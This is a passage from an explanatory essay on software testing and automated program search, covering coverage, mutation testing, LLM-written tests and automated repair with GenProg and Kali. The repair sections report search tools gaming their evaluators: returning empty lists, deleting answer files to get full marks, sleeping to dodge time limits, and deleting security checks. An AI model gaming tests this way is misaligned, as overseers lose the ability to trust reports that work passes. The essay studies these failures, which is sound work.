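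Langdon let these programs grow without limit for 1,000 generations, so they contained a lot of useless code. Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021), in *Dissipative Polynomials*, found a similar effect in ten expressions that were generated randomly rather than evolved, each with 12,500 additions and multiplications. They changed one part of each expression. Across 1,001 test inputs, nine of the changes had no effect on the final value, and the tenth altered 26 results very slightly.

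Both experiments used extremely deep calculations. In *Deep Mutations have Little Impact*, Langdon tested edited versions of a real image-processing program written in C. More than 53% of them compiled and produced identical output, and almost no change more than 30 function calls deep had a visible effect. But disturbances that altered the program's internal state and then disappeared accounted for only about 10% of cases overall.

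The effect may also be weaker for human mistakes. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) examined 386 real bugs and found no disappearing errors within individual methods, although they did occur with artificial faults. Many of the real bugs directly affected the returned value. Tests also miss faults for reasons other than distance from the output. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) describes tests that differed in what they detected even though the distance was the same. One cause is an expected answer that changes along with the fault, as when a test calculates the expected price using the same faulty tax function as the program.

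An edit that doesn't affect a program's output on any possible input is harmless, but one that affects it only on untested inputs can introduce a bug that the tests miss. Suppose a shop's program calculates `price - discount * quantity` and every test uses a discount of zero. An edit can make `quantity` wrong without changing any test result, and the first customer with a discount will pay the wrong price.

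### When neutral edits help

Neutral edits can let a search reach improvements that need more than one step. For instance, one edit might add code that calculates a value nothing uses yet, and a later edit might use that value to produce a better answer. A search that rejected the first edit could find the improvement only by making both changes at once. Schulte and colleagues cite experiments in which neutral changes helped searches design digital circuits. They also cite an experiment on robot movement in which periods of neutral change brought no measurable benefit.

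Some neutral variants fix bugs that nobody has found yet. To test this, Schulte and colleagues put five bugs into each of 11 programs and wrote a held-out test for each bug. They then made 5,000 neutral variants of each program without using the held-out tests. The variants fixed 12 of the 55 bugs, spread across eight of the programs. Most of the fixes changed code more than five lines away from the bug.

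Only 207 of the 55,000 variants, about one in 270, fixed a bug. The held-out tests checked only for the planted bugs, so the experiment can't show how many variants lost other untested behaviour, or whether any of those 207 did. A variant could, for example, avoid a crash by deleting the feature that caused it.

The researchers suggest running several variants side by side and investigating when their outputs differ. This would find possible bugs without assuming that any one variant is correct. It would also avoid the main risk of drift in an ordinary search, which returns a single program with whatever neutral edits it has collected.

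### Searches for speed and lower energy use

Pressure to reduce running time is a particular risk in genetic improvement. Checks for rare conditions take time even when nothing is wrong, so if the test suite doesn't include those conditions, removing the checks makes the program faster without failing any test.

*GEVO* (2020) presents a genetic search that makes programs for graphics processors run faster. *Understanding the Power of Evolutionary Computation for GPU Code Optimization* (2022) describes applying GEVO to a simulation called SIMCoV. The search removed several conditions that stopped the program from reading outside its grid of data. This change alone made the program 20% faster. The new version passed the original test on a small grid but crashed on a held-out grid of 2,500 by 2,500 points.

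Restoring the check would remove the speed gain, so the check was lost to selection for speed rather than to drift. The researchers needed a larger test and a manual fix to make the change safe. They added a border of zeros around the grid, so that reading just beyond its edge did no harm, and the program was still 14% faster than the original.

Lim, Guizzo and Petke (2020) compared hand-written and automatically generated test suites in searches for faster Java programs, using held-out tests to check for overfitting. They generated and tested 420,000 patches for ten programs of 14 to 52 lines, nine of which sorted numbers. Patches found with hand-written suites overfitted significantly less than those found with generated suites. Some patches made the programs faster and also passed the held-out tests. Because the programs were so short, the results are weak evidence of how often a search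 would damage a large application.

Some loss may be acceptable if users agree to it. In *Automatically Exploring Tradeoffs Between Software Output Fidelity and Energy Costs*, Dorn, Lacomis and colleagues look for programs that use less energy but produce less accurate output. A user might, for example, accept a slightly less accurate picture in return for longer battery life. Measuring accuracy lets users decide how much of it to give up, whereas a search can remove unmeasured behaviour without anyone agreeing to it.

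### Do language models edit code in the same way?

The experiments on neutral edits mostly used random changes. A language model can identify a condition that handles empty lists and keep it even if no test requires it. But it can also rewrite an entire function at once, which creates more chances to remove untested behaviour. The rates from random edits therefore don't apply directly to language models, whose rates could be higher or lower.

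*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the edit histories of 121 searches in which language models proposed the changes. The searches used four systems and five models on 16 tasks, six in mathematics and ten from programming contests. Another language model sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine overlapping types. In a sample of 200 edits, its labels exactly matched a researcher's for 74.5%.

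The most common type of edit adjusted numerical settings, such as how quickly a search reduces its step size. On the mathematical tasks, much of the later progress may have come from such adjustments. The researchers automatically tuned the settings of 15 programs from the middle of searches, using only 24 evaluations each. Thirteen then matched or beat the best program from the full search. Changing a number is less likely to remove a feature than deleting or replacing a block of code, but it can still fit a program too closely to its tests.

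Although each search ran for 100 rounds, the median final program was only four edits away from the starting program on the contest tasks and six on the mathematical ones. At the worked example's 6% risk per edit, unchecked behaviour would have a 78% chance of surviving four edits and a 69% chance of surviving six. But one edit by a language model can change far more code than one random edit, so the risk per edit may be quite different. For the chance of survival to fall to 29% after four edits, each edit would need a 27% chance of damaging the behaviour.

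Language models also put back code that the search had deleted. In the median search, about 30% of added lines repeated lines that an earlier edit had removed. Pelleriti and colleagues describe these lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to their appendix, the figure also counts lines that returned with different numbers, comments or spacing. The figure is still evidence that deleted code can return, but it doesn't show how often a search restores lost behaviour, because a returning line may do something different in a program that has since changed.

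Evidence from deliberately planted faults also suggests that language models make different kinds of changes from simple random tools. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares the two in OpenStack, a system for running cloud services. The language model's faults often changed more code and tended either to stay in one component or to disrupt the whole system. With small rule-based faults, the system more often kept running while the error spread. Tests would probably detect a system-wide failure. However, a model asked to create faults in a program may behave differently from one asked to improve it.

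Pelleriti and colleagues don't report what share of edits left the score unchanged, a figure needed to calculate neutral drift. They did compare scores on the public contest cases used in the searches with scores on held-out private cases. The private score rose along with the public one in nine of 30 results, fell in nine and didn't change in 12. Six of the nine falls were 200 rating points or fewer, but the largest was 1,995. They write that two of the four systems overfit on at least 30% of problems, but three are above that level in their table of results.

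These drops don't show which of the three processes caused them. The private cases also can't detect the loss of a feature that neither set checks, such as a clear error message for invalid input. To measure such losses, researchers could start with programs that have known features, leave those features untested during the search, and test them at the end.

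## Does higher coverage or a higher mutation score close the gap?

A suite with higher coverage or a higher mutation score is usually stronger, but neither figure can show that the suite would reject a wrong program. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, and the mutation score measures how many small deliberate faults they detect. Both figures depend on the program being tested, and a search keeps changing that program.

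### What each kind of coverage guarantees

A delivery company charges 5 for a parcel, adds 10 for express delivery or for a weight above 20 kilograms, and halves the bill for members:

```
def fee(weight, express, member):
    cost = 5
    if express or weight > 20:
        cost = cost + 10
    if member:
        cost = cost / 2
    return cost
```

The table gives one suite that achieves each kind of coverage in full, and a fault that the suite would miss.

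| Coverage | What the tests must do | A suite that achieves it | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Run every statement | A member's light express parcel | Everyone pays the extra 10 |
| Branch | Make each `if` true once and false once | The same test, plus a non-member's light standard parcel | Heavy parcels cost nothing extra |
| Condition | Make each part of each decision true once and false once | Those two tests, plus a non-member's heavy standard parcel | Members get no discount on light standard parcels |
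| Path | Take every route through the code | Light parcels only: express and standard, for members and non-members | Heavy parcels cost nothing extra |

A stricter kind, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself. For the first `if`, that means testing a parcel that is neither express nor heavy, one that is only express and one that is only heavy. The aviation standard DO-178B requires this coverage for the most safety-critical aircraft software. Path coverage, which requires testing every route through the code, is rarely practical because ten independent `if` statements in a row have 1,024 routes.

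A suite could satisfy all of these criteria and never try a parcel of exactly 20 kilograms. If the program had `>=` where it should have `>`, all the tests would pass. Fraser and Walkinshaw (2015), in *Assessing and generating test sets in terms of behavioural adequacy*, give a similar example. Their function sorts people into weight categories by body mass index, and five tests cover all its branches and paths. The function wrongly labels people with an index between 21 and 25 as overweight, but none of the tests uses an index in that range.

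The criteria also don't measure whether the tests check a program's output. If the path suite had no expected answers, it would still have 100% coverage, but it would accept any program that didn't crash.

### When the program is itself a candidate

Developers normally measure coverage on a program written to do the whole job. In a search, the program is a candidate that may do only part of the job, so a single test can completely cover one such as `return b`.

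Deleting untested code even raises coverage. The `route` function, which plans a driver's day, has five statements. Its tests always supply at least one stop, so they never run `return []`, and coverage is 80%. If an edit deletes the two statements that handle an empty list, the tests run all three that remain. Coverage rises to 100% and every test still passes, although the program has lost a feature.

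Missing code has the same effect. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) uses an exercise from HumanEval that asks for the rounded average of the whole numbers from n to m, in binary, or −1 if n is greater than m. The faulty program in the paper leaves out the −1 rule. One ordinary test runs every statement in that program. The test that exposes the fault, with n = 7 and m = 5, runs no additional statements, so anyone choosing tests by coverage would discard it as redundant.

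Coverage is more useful when measured on a program that the search can't change. In automated repair and genetic improvement, this can be the original program. If the tests don't run some part of it, the search could damage that part unnoticed. A search that starts from random programs or a short first attempt has no original program to measure.

Tambon and colleagues propose measuring tests against the task description instead. Their method splits the description into separate requirements and asks a language model whether a test fits the description. It then directs the model's attention to one requirement at a time. If this raises the model's confidence that the test fits, the test counts as covering that requirement. Tests generated to cover requirements revealed 49% of the faults on HumanEval and 57% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, compared with 18% and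 24% for tests generated to cover code. About half the faults still went undetected, and the method can't help with requirements missing from the description.

### How much code do real suites run?

Few large programs come close to full coverage. In *Code, test and coverage evolution in mature software systems*, Bailey and Cadar (2025) studied nine mature C and C++ projects over a combined 78 years of development. The coverage of the developers' own tests rose in most of the projects, but many patches were still poorly tested. The share of flaky tests also grew. These tests can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code, so a search that uses them can reject a good candidate or accept a bad one by chance.

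*CFIghter* (2025), which presents a tool for adding a security protection to older C and C++ programs, gives figures for four collections of standard Linux tools:

| Project | Lines that the tests run |
|---|---|
| coreutils (basic commands, such as copying files) | 75.3% |
| diffutils (comparing files) | 49.9% |
| util-linux (system administration) | 49.4% |
| findutils (searching for files) | 42.3% |

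A search could delete any of the remaining 58% of lines in findutils without failing a test, as long as the program still compiled.

Java projects may do somewhat better. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) looked for coverage figures in 50 mature projects and reports an average of 65.6% for the 14 where it found them. Projects that publish their coverage are probably better tested than those that don't, so the average for all 50 may well be lower.

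### How mutation testing works

Mutation testing measures whether a suite detects changes to a program. It has four steps:

1. Run the suite on the program. Every test has to pass, since otherwise a later failure would prove nothing.
2. Make many copies of the program, each with one small fault, such as `-` in place of `+`, `>=` in place of `>`, or a missing statement. Testers call these copies mutants.
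3. Run the suite on each mutant. If any test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant has survived.
4. Divide the number of killed mutants by the total to get the mutation score.

For the `fee` function, the mutant with `weight >= 20` survives every suite in the coverage table. Only a test with a parcel of exactly 20 kilograms kills it, so mutation testing can lead a tester to an input that no coverage criterion requires. Mutation testing also depends on the suite's checks, because without expected answers a suite could kill only the mutants that crash or never finish.

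Some mutants can't be killed. If all weights are whole kilograms, `weight >= 21` means the same as `weight > 20`, and no test can tell them apart. No general method can identify all such mutants, so a score below 100% doesn't always mean that a test is missing. Mutation testing can also be slow. Running a full ten-minute suite on each of 1,000 mutants takes about a week of computing time.

A mutant that survives the test suite would be a neutral change in a search, and the random edits that Schulte and colleagues made were in effect mutants. A mutation score therefore estimates how well a suite protects a program against drift, at least when the search makes the same kinds of edits as the mutation tool.

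But the mutation score has the same weakness as coverage when the program is a candidate. The three original median tests can kill every obvious mutant of `return b`, since at least one test fails if the program returns `a`, `c`, `b + 1` or 0 instead. A wrong program then gets both perfect coverage and a perfect mutation score.

Mutating the correct function, `max(min(a,b), min(max(a,b), c))`, is more useful. Swapping any one `min` for `max`, or the reverse, makes a test fail. Changing the first `a` to `b` makes no test fail, although this mutant returns 3 for (1,3,2), where the median is 2. A tester who sees this mutant survive can add (1,3,2) to the suite, which also rejects `return b`. But someone who already has the correct function doesn't need to search for it, unless they want a faster version.

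### Do its assumptions hold for programs found by search?

Mutation testing relies on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct code, so their faults are about as small as those in mutants. The coupling effect is that tests that catch small faults also catch most larger ones, as the input (1,3,2) does for the median.

Whether a search produces nearly correct code depends on where it starts. Genetic programming often starts from random programs, and a candidate such as `return b` is more than one small mistake away from a correct median function. The assumption that code is nearly correct fits automated repair and genetic improvement better, because they start from mostly working software and make small edits, many of them the same kinds that mutation tools make, though these edits add up over a long search.

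Language models write code that looks like a person's, but they can replace a whole function at once or leave out a requirement. The faulty averaging program never compares n and m, so a mutation tool has no comparison to change. A tool could produce the same fault by deleting the comparison from a correct program, but that again requires having a correct program.

Selection is a more serious problem for the coupling effect. Even if a suite that kills every mutant also rejects 99.9% of programs with larger faults, a search that tries 10,000 of these faulty programs will find about ten that pass, and it may return one of them. So the coupling effect can hold for nearly all faults and still fail for the program the user receives.

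### Does coverage predict which suites find faults?

Researchers have debated this for more than a decade, and much of the debate is about suite size. They usually report a correlation, which is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. By a common convention, a correlation below 0.4 is weak and one above 0.7 is strong.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built many test suites for large Java projects by drawing tests at random from each project's full set, and measured each suite's effectiveness by its mutation score. Larger suites and suites with higher coverage were more effective. But when they compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness typically fell to low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better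 than simple ones. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but shouldn't be a quality target.

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), a review on the software research site It Will Never Work in Theory, interprets the paper's result to mean that most of the predictive value lies in the number of tests. That may go too far. Larger suites find more faults partly because they run more code, and comparing suites of equal size removes this benefit. Suites of equal size from the same project may also cover much the same code, leaving little difference in coverage from which to predict effectiveness.

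The answer also depends on who is asking, because a developer usually has one suite and wants to know whether it is good, rather than which of a thousand random suites is best. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce studied the developer's question in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), using suites from many open-source projects, and found that statement coverage predicted mutation scores better than branch or path coverage did.

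Both of these studies used mutants in place of real faults. In *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) found that suites that kill more mutants also detect more real faults, independently of coverage. But Papadakis and colleagues later found that this relationship, too, largely disappears among suites of the same size.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) revisited the question of size and proposed a measure called probabilistic coupling, which estimates how likely a suite that meets a given goal is to detect a given fault. If eight of the ten tests that kill a mutant also expose a bug, a suite that kills the mutant with one of those ten, chosen at random, has an 80% chance of finding the bug. This is closer to what a tester wants to know than a correlation over thousands of suites. But the measure still describes faults that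 arose independently of the tests, and the faults left by a search did not arise that way.

### The replication with language models

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the comparison with tests written by language models. The study used 318 methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects with a faulty and a fixed version of each program. Eleven models, two of them in two modes, wrote a suite for each version of each method, producing 8,268 suites with 101,123 tests in total. A suite counted as detecting the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the faulty one.

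The researchers first looked at the suites that the models had written from the fixed code. They calculated correlations within each model, by drawing random samples of 100 methods, and across models, with one average per model setting. The table gives the correlations with the share of bugs detected:

| Measure | Within one model | Across models | Across models, ten tests per suite |
|---|---|---|---|
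| Statement coverage | Mostly below 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Branch coverage | Mostly below 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mutation score | Weak | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Unlike the earlier studies, this one found little sign that suite size explains the results. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because their models wrote each suite for a single method, so a longer suite may only mean that the method had more to test. In the earlier studies, a larger suite was a larger random sample of a project's tests.

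The high correlations across models are weaker evidence for coverage than they look. They come from only 13 settings. A better model probably writes tests that both run more code and check it more carefully, so making one model's tests cover more code might find few extra bugs. The correlations also depend on how the researchers combined the methods. When they pooled the branches of all methods instead of averaging over methods, the correlation for branch coverage at ten tests per suite fell from 0.86 to 0.35 and was no longer statistically significant.

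The low correlations within a model are also limited evidence, because each model wrote only one suite per version of a method. Two samples from the same model therefore differ mainly in which methods they contain, and comparing them can't show whether a second suite with higher coverage for the same method would have been better.

When the models wrote tests from the faulty code, coverage was only weakly related to detecting the bug, both within models and across them. One faulty method compares two pieces of text and wrongly reports a difference when Java stores the same text in two forms. A model that read this code wrote a test requiring the wrong answer, but wrote one requiring the right answer when given the fixed code. Mutation scores don't help here because they require a suite that passes on the program, which excludes the tests that would expose the bug.

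A search that generates tests from its own candidates has the same problem. Tests based on what `return b` does would expect 1 for (2,1,3). They would cover the whole program and kill its mutants, but they would pass the faulty program and fail a corrected one.

### Documented behaviour that no test checks

Holmes, who worked on the 2014 study, has since tried to measure untested behaviour directly. In *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores*, Paul and Holmes (2026) used a language model to list what users would expect each of 8,922 methods in ten Java libraries to do, based on the methods' documentation and code. The model listed 20,729 behaviours and, after comparing them with the tests, flagged 5,083 as untested. Paul and Holmes checked samples by hand and estimated that 71% of the flags were correct, so about 17.5% of the listed behaviours had no test. They consider this a lower bound because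 the model may have missed other gaps.

One of the methods returns an empty array, and its documentation says it returns the same array every time. Its one test runs all of the method's code but checks only that the array is empty. An edit that created a new array on every call would pass the test but break any program that relied on getting the same array.

High coverage and mutation scores didn't rule out untested behaviour. Paul and Holmes report at least one untested behaviour in 38.2% of methods with full line coverage and in 29.6% of methods with a perfect mutation score. These figures seem to include false alarms from the model that flagged the behaviours, so the true shares are probably lower. They also found that 85% of the flagged behaviours were in methods with more than 90% line coverage, which is unsurprising because 92% of all the methods had coverage that high.

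A method's line coverage had a correlation of only 0.11 with the share of its expected behaviours that the tests check. For the mutation score, the correlation was 0.38, so killing mutants does slightly more than running code to protect documented behaviour. The unchecked behaviours often involved errors that a method should report, side effects, and empty or missing inputs, all of which ordinary tests can check.

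On four of the libraries, two automatic test generators that don't use the documentation missed a larger share of the expected behaviours than the developers' own suites did. EvoSuite, which searches for tests that run more code, missed 20.6%, and ASTER, which uses a language model, missed 27.1%. The developers' suites missed about 16%, although the comparisons don't cover exactly the same methods.

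### What do tests written by language models leave out?

Coverage can no longer be used to tell good from bad among the test suites that current models write. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten model settings and four prompts on 100 Python classes. When the tests ran, coverage was close to its maximum for every combination of setting and prompt. Mutation scores were also high, between 90.2% and 96.2% for the ten settings.

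Wrong programs written by people are harder to catch. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected failed programming contest submissions for *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* Most submissions fail in a few common ways, so a mediocre suite can reject nearly all of them. The researchers therefore selected programs whose patterns of failure on the official tests overlapped as little as possible. They also dropped any program that failed more than 80% of the tests. The best combination of model and method produced tests that rejected only about 60% of the 9,347 remaining programs. This selection makes the task deliberately difficult, but it reasonably approximates a search, which discards obviously wrong programs early and keeps the ones that are hard to catch.

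In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined which checks are missing. Four models, using four prompting methods, wrote 14,320 test files for 895 complex Java functions. About 72% of the files were usable. In 623 of the unusable files, a test expected the wrong answer, and the code it ran before failing could still count towards coverage.

The usable tests concentrated on ordinary inputs. They included both values of a true-or-false input about 93% of the time, but an empty string or list only 39% of the time, a missing value (null) 35% and a negative number 24%. Tests can cover every branch despite such omissions. If a function checks whether a string is null or empty, one empty string and one ordinary string cover both branches without testing null.

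These percentages probably overstate the problem. The analysis couldn't determine the value of 29% of the inputs, and it didn't count them toward what the tests covered. It also counted a missing value as a case to test wherever Java's types allow one, even if the function was never meant to accept it.

Tests missed changes to error handling more often than changes to the handling of unusual inputs. When Shi and colleagues emptied the blocks of code that deal with an error, a test assertion failed in only 10% of cases. They didn't count crashes, which would also make a search reject a candidate, so a search would catch somewhat more of these edits. PIT, a widely used mutation tool for Java, created mutants for only 1.4% of the statements that report an error, so a suite could get a high mutation score without testing whether the program reports errors.

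The tests were better at checking results. They detected 84% of changes to returned values, but only a third of the changes that replaced an object's contents with default values.

Some of the gaps depend on the prompt. When GPT-5.4 received only the code and basic instructions, its tests tried missing values in 33% of the cases where they applied. When it first had to plan which inputs and errors to test, the figure rose to 66%. Telling it which mutants had survived raised the figure only to 69%.

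## What did automated program repair show?

Automated repair gave researchers their first detailed evidence of how automated search behaves when the test suite is limited. In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source C programs for about eight dollars each. Three years later, other researchers examined the patches and found correct ones for only two of the bugs.

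### How GenProg looks for a repair

GenProg only deletes code or copies it from elsewhere in the program, so it never writes a new statement. It uses a weighted count of passed tests to choose which patches to develop further. According to Smith and colleagues, it targets statements that run in failing tests, especially those that run in no passing test. Once a patch passes every test, GenProg removes any unnecessary edits from it.

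GenProg assumes that the code needed for a repair often exists somewhere in the program already, an idea researchers call the plastic surgery hypothesis. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by GenProg's developers, names this as one of its key assumptions. The hypothesis holds only some of the time. Qi and colleagues cite a study of more than 7,000 changes that people made to six open-source programs, in which existing lines of code were enough to build only 3% to 17% of the changes.

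The score also gives the search little guidance. Suppose a program passes 100 tests and fails one, and GenProg awards one point for passing each of the 100 and ten for passing the other. The original program scores 100 and a plausible patch scores 110. An edit that partly fixes the bug still fails the last test, so it scores at most 100, no better than an edit that does nothing. Most of the 105 bugs had only one failing test, and Qi and colleagues argue that the evolutionary search could therefore easily become a random one. TrpAutoRepair, also known as RSRepair, searches purely at random, and its developers reported that it found patches faster than GenProg and with fewer attempts.

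### An empty list and a deleted answer file

Some of the best-known stories about GenProg come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers for first-hand accounts of surprising results and published 32 of them as anecdotes, which show that such results can happen but not how often.

In one story, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. Checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have ruled this program out.

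Lehman and colleagues also describe a different set of experiments, though they don't say which tool the researchers used. The evaluator compared each program's output with the right answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the evaluator gave full marks whenever the files were missing. The deletion raised the other candidates' scores too, so a researcher who looked at only one high-scoring program might not have found the cause.

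In a third case, the evaluator limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses almost no processor time, so it never reached the limit. Lehman and colleagues report that in all three cases the researchers eventually got improved programs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

### How many of the 55 repairs were real?

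Qi and colleagues downloaded the published patches of GenProg, RSRepair and AE, a later tool that searches without randomness. They applied each patch, ran the program on the original test inputs and compared its outputs with the correct ones. They then judged whether each plausible patch fixed the bug, using tests as well as reading the code. For each wrong patch they had a test that exposed the fault, and the human developers' version of the program passed the new tests that the researchers wrote.

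| Tool | Bugs attempted | Bugs reported as repaired | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

They checked only the first five RSRepair patches for each bug, so its figures may be slightly too low. They also point out that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what a program does. Even so, GenProg correctly repaired at most two of the 69 real bugs.

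The drop from 55 to 18 has a different cause from the drop from 18 to two. Of the 414 patches that GenProg's developers had published, 304 failed the tests they were supposed to have passed. Nearly all of these failures were in two programs.

For php, the fault was in GenProg's own test harness, the code that runs the tests and collects the results. The php developers had written their test script in php, and the harness ran it on the patched version, so a bad patch could break the script meant to detect it. The harness also read only part of the script's status code, and that part was zero both when the tests passed and when the script crashed. GenProg could therefore accept a patch because it made php crash.

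In libtiff, a set of tools for image files, the tests themselves were weak. Of 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that a tool finished with status zero, meaning that it reported no error, so a tool that wrote the wrong image would pass. Qi and colleagues understood that libtiff's own developers, rather than researchers, had written these scripts, so a company that ran a repair tool on libtiff would have had the same weak checks.

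These two problems led GenProg to accept 137 wrong patches for libtiff and either 138 or 167 for php, depending on the passage of the paper. The higher figure is probably right, since 137 and 167 add up to the reported total of 304.

The other 110 patches gave the correct output on every test input. Only five of them were correct, three for one bug and two for another. The remaining 105 were wrong in ways that no test input revealed, so better scripts alone would not have caught them.

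### Why did so many patches delete code?

GenProg produced 110 plausible patches, and 104 of them had the same effect as a single deletion, or as a single added `return` or `exit` that stops the code after it from running. The same was true of 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. Some of these patches looked complicated, but their extra edits had no effect.

For example, suppose `check_address` in the earlier `route` function wrongly rejects addresses that contain an apostrophe, and the one failing test uses such an address. No test supplies an address that doesn't exist. Deleting the check makes the failing test pass and breaks no other test, so the patch gets a perfect score, but it also lets every misspelt address through. This is exploitation rather than neutral drift, because the deletion itself raises the score.

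Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in real programs:

- In libtiff, a check for numbers too large to store contained a mistake. The patches removed the check and brought back a known security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the user's machine.
- In the compression tool gzip, the patches left the program unable to decompress ordinary files.
- In lighttpd, a web server, the program stopped when it met an unknown setting in its configuration file. The patches removed the check, and the server then started with such files.

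The last patch is wrong but may be useful, since some users would prefer a server that ignores an unknown setting to one that doesn't start. Some patches stopped other programs from releasing memory they no longer needed. That usually wastes memory, but Qi and colleagues note that human developers sometimes work around difficult memory bugs in the same way.

People may not notice that such patches are wrong. In an earlier study, developers answered maintenance questions about programs patched by GenProg as accurately as about programs patched by humans, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues suggest that this is less surprising given that most of the patches only remove code. They found no indication of whether any of the developers had thought the patches were wrong.

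### A tool that can only delete

To test how much the more complicated edits contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a repair tool that only removes functionality. It can force the condition of an `if` to be always true or always false, insert a `return`, or delete a statement or block. It tries these edits in a fixed order on the 500 most suspicious statements, producing fewer than 1,700 candidate patches for each bug in their results table.

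On the same 105 bugs, with the test scripts corrected, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct patches for three. GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for two. AE's totals were the same as Kali's, although AE could also copy code and appears to have had a much larger search space. Kali usually found a patch within an hour. It searched the whole program, while GenProg's users had to name the file that contained the bug.

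Kali's three correct patches show that deletion is sometimes the right repair. For two of the bugs, the human developers also just deleted an `if` statement. For most of the other 24, a correct repair required code that Kali couldn't write, but its patches still passed the tests. If a tool with this limitation can produce as many plausible patches as the others, a high count is weak evidence that a tool can repair programs.

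Qi and colleagues don't recommend Kali for fixing bugs, but they think its patches can help a developer find them. By their classification, 13 of the 24 wrong patches changed the same line of code as the developers' fix.

### What happened with stronger tests?

Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on every combination of bug and random seed that had led to a wrong patch. The reruns produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests to expose these patches, GenProg found no patches.

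They offer two possible explanations. GenProg's edits may be unable to produce a correct patch for most of these bugs, or they may be able to, but the search is too inefficient to find one because the score rises only when a patch passes the last failing test.

The evidence favours the first explanation. The repair tool SPR can write new conditions as well as copy code, and its search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs. GenProg's search space contained only three of those patches. GenProg had already repaired two bugs correctly, so a more efficient search would probably have added little. The comparison doesn't rule out the second explanation, because GenProg could still be able to reach correct patches that SPR can't.

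Stronger test suites stopped GenProg's wrong patches but did not lead it to more correct ones. Qi and colleagues summarize this by saying that stronger suites don't help, which is true if the aim is to get more correct patches. But a developer is better off with no patch than with one that reopens a security hole. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers wrote the new tests after seeing the wrong patches, and they still needed a second round of tests to stop them all.

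Other results at the time were similar. GenProg's first two papers had covered 11 bugs, and Qi and colleagues judged nine of the repairs wrong. The two correct ones were in example programs of fewer than 30 lines. Qi and colleagues also cite a study in which other researchers ran GenProg, Kali and a third tool on 224 bugs in Java programs. Those researchers examined 42 plausible patches by hand and were sure that only eight were correct.

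### A controlled experiment on 998 student bugs

The 105 bugs came from real software, but each program had a single test suite, so the researchers couldn't vary the tests and measure the effect. Smith and colleagues could, because each of their homework programs had two independent suites, the instructor's and a generated one. They collected 998 faulty versions of six short programs from a course of about 200 students. Most of the generated tests came from running KLEE, a tool that looks for inputs that reach every branch of a program, on a reference solution.

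In the main experiment, the repair tools used the instructor's tests to guide the repair, and the generated tests were used to evaluate the result. Of the 998 versions, 778 passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. GenProg and TrpAutoRepair each tried to repair all 778, using test suites of four sizes and 20 random seeds, for a total of 62,240 attempts per tool. GenProg found a plausible patch in 26% of attempts and TrpAutoRepair in 31%. Each tool found at least one plausible patch for nearly 60% of the programs.

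The median patches from GenProg and TrpAutoRepair each passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the averages were 68.7% and 72.1%, respectively. For a program with eight held-out tests, a 75% pass rate would mean failing two, although the patch had passed every test used in the search. Smith and colleagues also tried AE, whose median was 50%.

#### More tests

Smith and colleagues gave the tools random samples of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the instructor's suite. They call this percentage "coverage", meaning the share of the suite the tool received rather than code coverage. When the tools received more tests, their patches passed more of the held-out tests. The trend was clear but explained only a small part of the differences between patches.

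#### Who wrote the tests

The instructor's tests led to much better patches than the generated tests did, and this was the largest effect in the study. The generated tests ran every branch of the reference solution, so good coverage didn't ensure good patches. For example, GenProg's nonsensical patch passed the generated median tests because they contained repeated numbers.

But the comparison has a weakness, because swapping the suites changed both the tests that guided the repair and the tests that judged it. If the generated tests are easier to pass, patches built with the instructor's tests were also judged by an easier suite. Judging all the patches by a third suite would have separated the two effects.

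#### How good the program was at the start

TrpAutoRepair was more likely to do harm when the original program already passed most of its tests, since such a program has few failures left to fix and a lot of working behavior that a patch can break. GenProg, on average, broke more held-out tests than it fixed in programs that had passed less than 75% of the original tests, and it barely improved the better ones. The GenProg results don't fit Smith and colleagues' conclusion that both tools tend to damage good programs and improve bad ones.

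#### Beginners and tools

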